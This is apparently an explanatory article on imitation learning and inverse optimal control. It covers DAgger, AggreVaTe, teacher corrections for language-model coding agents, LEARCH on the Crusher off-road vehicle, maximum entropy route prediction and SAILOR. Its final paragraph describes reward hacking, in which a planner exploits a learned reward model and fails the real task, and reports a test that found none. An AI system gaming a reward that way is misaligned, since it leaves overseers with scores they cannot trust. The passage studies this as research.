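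Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), learns from the teacher's cost-to-go instead of the teacher's preferred action. The cost-to-go is the total cost of taking an action and then letting the teacher finish the task. The program runs the current policy up to a random time and tries an action, then the teacher takes over until the end and the program records the cost-to-go. It adds this example to the earlier ones and trains a policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

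Suppose drifting wide on an open road adds 2 to the cost-to-go and the same drift beside a cliff adds 500. DAgger counts each drift as one mistake, while AggreVaTe counts them as 2 and 500. If a policy can't avoid both errors, training with AggreVaTe therefore favors the drift on the open road. The guarantee no longer needs a separate factor u, because the training error already includes how much each mistake adds to the cost-to-go.

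This information is slow to collect. A drive of 1,000 steps can give DAgger 1,000 labels, but it gives AggreVaTe, in its basic form, one cost estimate for one action. The teacher's cost-to-go can also be too low for a learner who can't drive as well. Ross and Bagnell describe a teacher who takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs because it is faster than the safe road. If no available policy can stay on the narrow road, AggreVaTe may still choose it, since the recorded costs are for the teacher driving the rest of the way.

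### The price of constant labeling

Even plain DAgger demands a lot of a human teacher. The pilot in the forest experiment had to steer a drone that did not respond to the joystick, and without that feedback tended to steer too sharply, so the researchers added a line to the video that moved with the joystick. They also let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed, because the drone's sudden turns were hard to follow live. To prevent crashes, the pilot could take control or force a landing, so the data left out some dangerous situations that DAgger would ideally include. DAgger's guarantee still holds if some policy can stay within the safe region.

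Several later methods need the teacher's help less often. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes three of them. SafeDAgger queries the teacher when it predicts that the learner will deviate from the teacher, ThriftyDAgger keeps interventions within a set budget, and HG-DAgger lets a person decide when to step in. HG-DAgger needs fewer labels, but the person still has to watch the learner.

*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) reduces the teacher's work per request. When the robot's uncertainty passes a threshold, the program shows the teacher its planned action. The teacher can approve it, supply a better one or relabel it as the right action for a different goal. Approved and relabeled actions become training examples without a new demonstration. This method suits decisions such as where to grasp an object, but not a drone's steering commands, which nobody could review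 ten times a second.

### Corrections for language-model agents

Labeling is easier to arrange when the teacher is another program. For example, language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, can learn from a stronger model. They also face the feedback problem Bagnell describes, because each command and its result become part of the input for the next decision.

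*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to fixing software bugs. The learner starts a task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns a stronger model, the teacher, takes over and finishes it. The method keeps the run only if the repaired code passes its tests, and trains the learner only on the teacher's turns. In one run the learner failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and then the teacher found and fixed it, so the early mistakes were recoverable in the sense that u measures.

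The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A learner with 32 billion parameters, already trained on 2,000 demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 31.2% of them. Training it on 3,000 more demonstrations raised this to 36.0%. With 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations, about a third fewer examples, it reached 39.0%. With 961 corrected runs and 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 40.0%.

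Training on the learner's own turns as well cut the score to 31.8%, even though every run had ended in success. DAgger avoids this problem because it never uses the learner's actions as labels. Lauffer and colleagues' method differs from DAgger in that the teacher's choices determine which situations come up after the handover. They acknowledge that it lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original DAgger. Their program randomly chooses whether the learner or the teacher acts at each turn, reduces the teacher's share over time and records the teacher's preferred action at every turn. They also tried a single handover, as in AggreVaTe, but still used action labels instead of costs. The models were smaller, and the test used 466 of the 500 problems.

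| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher demonstrations only | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover to the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation also trains on situations the learner reaches, but it needs the teacher's probabilities for each piece of text, which many commercial providers do not release. DAgger leads on-policy distillation by about 17 or 18 problems.

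The teacher's time still costs money. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) counted the full cost, including corrections that the researchers later discarded. On 70 command-line tasks, letting the teacher continue for three turns beat the best model trained on demonstrations by 5.4 percentage points, at 83% lower teacher cost. The margin is uncertain because there were so few tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 10.4 points. On a question-answering test, the gain was only half a point and the saving was 20%.

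On the command-line tasks, asking the teacher to correct three turns instead of one raised the score by 7.8 points. It cost only 11% more, because the teacher has to read the whole history before its first correction and can reuse most of that work for the next two.

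## Inferring the cost function behind behavior

DAgger trains a policy that reacts to what the camera shows. A robot crossing several kilometers of open country also has to plan, and for that it needs a cost function. Bagnell's example is Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle from a research program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Over years of field tests, Crusher drove thousands of kilometers through woodland, marsh and dense vegetation with little human help. People gave it waypoints, which Bagnell says were typically 0.5 to 10 kilometers apart. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) gives the spacing as 0.2 to 2 kilometers.

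### Crusher's cost map

Crusher's perception system used cameras and laser range finders to describe each cell of a map by features such as color, texture and slope. A cost function turned each cell's features into a single number, and a planner looked for the path with the lowest total. The robot drove a short way along that path, updated the map and planned again.

Engineers at first wrote the cost function by hand. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* that this was laborious because a cell could have dozens of features, many with no obvious relation to difficulty. An engineer can't easily say, for example, whether a bluish tint makes ground more dangerous. Engineers also had to set costs that reflected trade-offs, such as how far the robot should push through dense vegetation to avoid a small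 ditch. The paper remarks that people are good at driving off road but not at articulating their preferences.

Every change needed testing on the robot or in simulation, and a new sensor or planner could require retuning the whole function. Bagnell writes that this piece of code took more changes and engineering effort than any other, citing Silver's thesis (2010), *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*. A program that labels terrain as bush, rock or grass simplifies the task, but somebody still has to set a cost for each label.

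In inverse optimal control, an expert drives a robot through representative terrain, and a program searches for a cost function that gives the expert's route the lowest cost, or close to it.

Bagnell credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with the observation that cost functions carry over to new situations better than policies do. In route finding, for example, a road's length and surface don't depend on the destination, but the correct turn at a junction does. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) give an example with 1,000 road segments that have three exits each. If every case is stored separately, a reward function needs about 3,000 learned numbers, while a policy covering every destination needs about 3 million. Bagnell would learn a policy directly only when planning takes too much computation.

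Many researchers call this approach inverse reinforcement learning. Bagnell prefers "inverse optimal control" because the learner usually knows how the system responds to actions and lacks only the reward function, whereas in reinforcement learning the system is unknown. He also wants to acknowledge the problem's origin in control theory. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman showed how to determine whether a given linear controller is optimal under some cost function, for systems with one input and one output. Work since 2000 has extended the idea to general decision problems, using examples of behavior instead of a formula for the controller. Two papers Bagnell co-wrote, from 2008 and 2023, nonetheless have "inverse reinforcement learning" in their titles.

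### Learning to Search

Bagnell explains the method through LEARCH (Learning to Search). It extends maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) introduced in *Maximum Margin Planning*. As Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell describe it in *Learning to Search*, each round has four steps:

1. Compute the cost of every cell and find the cheapest path.
2. Compare this path with the teacher's. Mark the cells that only the planner crossed for an increase in cost, and those that only the teacher crossed for a decrease.
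3. Fit a predictor that takes the features of a cell and gives the direction in which its cost should change.
4. Add a fraction of the predictor's output to the cost function and start again.

The predictor spreads each correction to similar terrain, so raising the cost of one bush also raises the cost of others on the map. The program adjusts the logarithm of the cost because many planners require positive costs, and the exponential of any number is positive.

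Suppose every cell starts with a cost of 1. The planner cuts through 3 cells of bushes for a total of 3, while the teacher drives around them over 5 cells of grass, for a total of 5. The program raises the log-cost of bushes by 0.3 and lowers that of grass by 0.3. The two paths now cost

planner: 3 × e^0.3 ≈ 4.05

teacher: 5 × e^−0.3 ≈ 3.70

so the planner switches to the teacher's path.

The difference of 0.35 is small, and slightly different bushes on another map could reverse it. LEARCH can therefore subtract a discount from the cost of cells away from the teacher's path during training. With a discount of 0.2 per bush cell, the path through the bushes would cost 4.05 − 0.60 = 3.45. The planner would still choose that path, so the program would keep adjusting the costs. The discount is not applied after training, which leaves the teacher's path with a margin of safety.

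Silver and colleagues compared a learned cost map with an engineered one for a site of about 60 square kilometers, both based on satellite images. A team member who had not worked directly on these cost maps drew the test routes. By one measure, paths planned on the learned map differed from those routes 23% less than paths planned on the engineered map. In a field test of about 6.5 kilometers, Crusher averaged 2.59 meters per second with the learned map and 2.38 with the engineered one. On another course of about 6 kilometers, the speeds were 2.32 and 2.23. Two comparisons are weak evidence of a speed advantage, but the team was confident enough in the learned maps to make them the default in 2007. Crusher used them for more than 600 kilometers of driving monitored by the program's sponsor.

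The learned costs depend on the teacher's purpose as well as the terrain. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* describes a planner that searched for paths through heavy vegetation after demonstrations of "stealthy" driving.

### A probability for every route

LEARCH predicts one best path, but people don't always take the same route between the same two places. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every path a probability instead:

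p(path) ∝ exp(−cost)

If the only two paths have costs of 1 and 2, their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Conversely, if drivers take the first path nine times in ten, the program will fit costs that differ by ln 9, or about 2.2.

The exponential formula above follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the teacher's average for each feature. The principle selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which adds no preferences beyond those averages. To find the weights, the program compares the teacher's feature averages with the model's and raises the cost of any feature whose average is higher under the model. LEARCH makes a similar comparison, but with a single planned path instead of an average over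 all paths.

Some earlier models assigned probabilities to each action separately, which can distort the probabilities of whole routes. For example, suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, but one branches off at the first junction and the other two separate later. A model that gives the options at each junction equal probability assigns one half to the route that branches off first and a quarter to each of the others. The maximum entropy model assigns one third to each route.

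Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The researchers discarded about 30% of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, circular or noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. Each model received the start and destination and predicted the route.

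| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, cheapest path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model was significantly better than the others on both measures, though its lead over the action-based model was small. It still missed the 90% mark on nearly half the trips. Its 22 features covered road type, speed, lanes and turns, but not the weather or the time of day, which can affect a driver's choice.

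The same model can predict where a driver is going. A driver who has headed west for several miles is unlikely to be going to a destination in the east, because the route so far would be a high-cost way to get there. The program combines this evidence with how often people travel to each destination.

Barnes and colleagues later applied these methods to Google Maps, on a network with about 200 million states. In a test on selected metropolitan areas, the maximum entropy method predicted the driver's exact route for 50.1% of car trips, compared with 46.8% for LEARCH with the same kind of reward function. LEARCH takes less computation to train because it needs only an ordinary shortest-path search, but it is less robust to noisy data.

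Their own method, RHIP (Receding Horizon Inverse Planning), uses the probabilistic model for a set number of steps and a shortest-path search for the rest. It reached 50.3% in the same test. Worldwide, it raised exact matches for driving to 49.6%, from 42.8% with travel times and hand-designed penalties, a relative improvement of about 16%. For two-wheelers, which they tested only in selected areas, the improvement was 24.1%.

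### Why the true cost function stays hidden

A cost function can predict behavior well without being the one the teacher had in mind. In the bush example, the teacher's choice shows only that 3 bush cells cost more than 5 grass cells, so a bush cell must cost more than 1.67 times as much as a grass cell. Ratios of 2 and 100 both fit. If another map offers a choice between 3 bush cells and a 10-cell detour over grass, a planner using a ratio of 2 will drive through the bushes, at a cost of 6 instead of 10, while a planner using 100 will go around.

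More demonstrations can narrow the range of possible cost functions but can't remove all the ambiguity. Doubling every cost leaves the lowest-cost path unchanged, and if every cost is zero, all paths are equally good. The maximum entropy model does fix a scale, because doubling the costs makes the lowest-cost path more probable, but this depends on the relationship it assumes between cost and probability.

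The teacher may also not be optimal under any cost function the program can represent. Bagnell points out that people do not choose optimally in any reasonable sense, and that the world they act in is more complicated than the model. Ratliff and colleagues describe a driver who swings unnecessarily wide around an obstacle on uniform grass. The program cannot distinguish one patch of grass from another, so a tighter path always has a lower total cost, whatever positive cost it assigns to grass. LEARCH keeps lowering that cost, which can spoil what it has learned from other routes. Adjusting for the different lengths of the two paths reduced this problem and improved the match with new routes.

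Recordings can also mislead the program about what a driver intended. A driver may plan to go straight ahead, discover a dead end and turn back, leaving an unplanned detour in the data. Silver and colleagues filtered out moments that were inconsistent with the rest of the drive.

Researchers have therefore pursued two substitute goals. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed matching the teacher's total reward without identifying the reward function, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the learner's paths contain the same average amounts of grass, bushes and every other feature as the teacher's, the two earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. This guarantee doesn't cover anything the teacher cares about that isn't among the features. Many policies can also have the same averages but behave very differently, as Ratliff and colleagues note.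 The maximum entropy method picks one of them.

Maximum margin planning aims to match the teacher's behavior, for example by keeping the planned path close to the demonstrated one. It uses the cost function only to produce similar plans and does not assume that the teacher is optimizing anything. Ziebart and colleagues object that this approach has serious drawbacks when no cost function makes the demonstrated path both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which is common with imperfect teachers. The method's lower score on the taxi data is consistent with that criticism.

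Bagnell considers the two goals surprisingly close. Methods that match behavior can also guarantee good performance under the teacher's reward function, if there is one. The maximum entropy method matches the teacher's reward, and its weights are also the ones that make the demonstrated paths most probable. Under either goal, the learned cost of a left turn is best read as a number that helps predict routes, since other numbers might fit equally well. Bagnell's examples concern driving, walking and placing a robot's feet, and he does not extend the argument to human values in general.

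### Combining planning with recovery from mistakes

Bagnell's remark that existing methods rarely handle both compounding errors and planning needs some qualification. If Crusher leaves its intended path, it can plan a new one from its current position without a demonstration from there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), which Bagnell co-wrote, argues more broadly that inverse reinforcement learning methods repeatedly run the learner's own policy during training, so training exposes the policy to the consequences of its mistakes before it is used.

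Inferring a cost function can require an enormous amount of practice when the learner lacks a map and a fast search algorithm, both of which Crusher had. Such a learner has to find good behavior by trial and error every time the estimated reward changes. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of interactions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. With two actions and 100 steps, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible action sequences.

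When practice runs start from situations in the demonstrations, the learner doesn't have to search for the important places itself. But errors can again grow with the square of the horizon. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes these starting points with ordinary ones.

SAILOR (Searching Across Imagined Latents Online for Recovery) reduces the need for practice by learning a model of the world in which to plan. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) designed it for robot arms that work from camera images, and describe it in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*. It has four learned parts:

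- The base policy, a diffusion policy trained by behavior cloning, proposes the next eight actions.
- The world model predicts what would happen if the robot carried them out.
- The reward model scores the predicted situations by how closely they resemble the teacher's demonstrations.
- The critic estimates the rewards that would follow after the eighth action.

At each step, a planner tries 256 variations on the proposed actions in the world model and uses the best ones to guide the next set. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the plan and plans again. The search is much shorter than Crusher's, which extended to the goal, so SAILOR relies on the critic to estimate longer-term consequences.

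After the initial demonstrations, the robot practices without needing a person to correct it. The program updates the world model from equal amounts of demonstration and practice data, and from time to time trains the base policy on the planner's choices. This is a form of DAgger in which the planner replaces the teacher.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door and placing a can in the correct bin. It outperformed a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations on every task, with between 1 and 100 demonstrations depending on the task. On three tasks, they gave the cloned policy up to 200 demonstrations, about 5 to 10 times as many as SAILOR had. Its performance leveled off after about 100 and stayed below SAILOR's. An inverse reinforcement learning method without a world model also did worse, even with five times as much practice.

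SAILOR outperformed cloning, but it used 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice per task. At ten actions a second, 500,000 steps on a physical robot would take about 14 hours, not counting time to reset the objects. SAILOR's advantage is therefore clearest where demonstrations are hard to collect and long practice is practical.

A planner may also find actions that score well on a learned reward model but fail at the real task, a problem called reward hacking. Jain and colleagues tested for this by running the planner with up to eight times as many variations as in training, and found no drop in performance.
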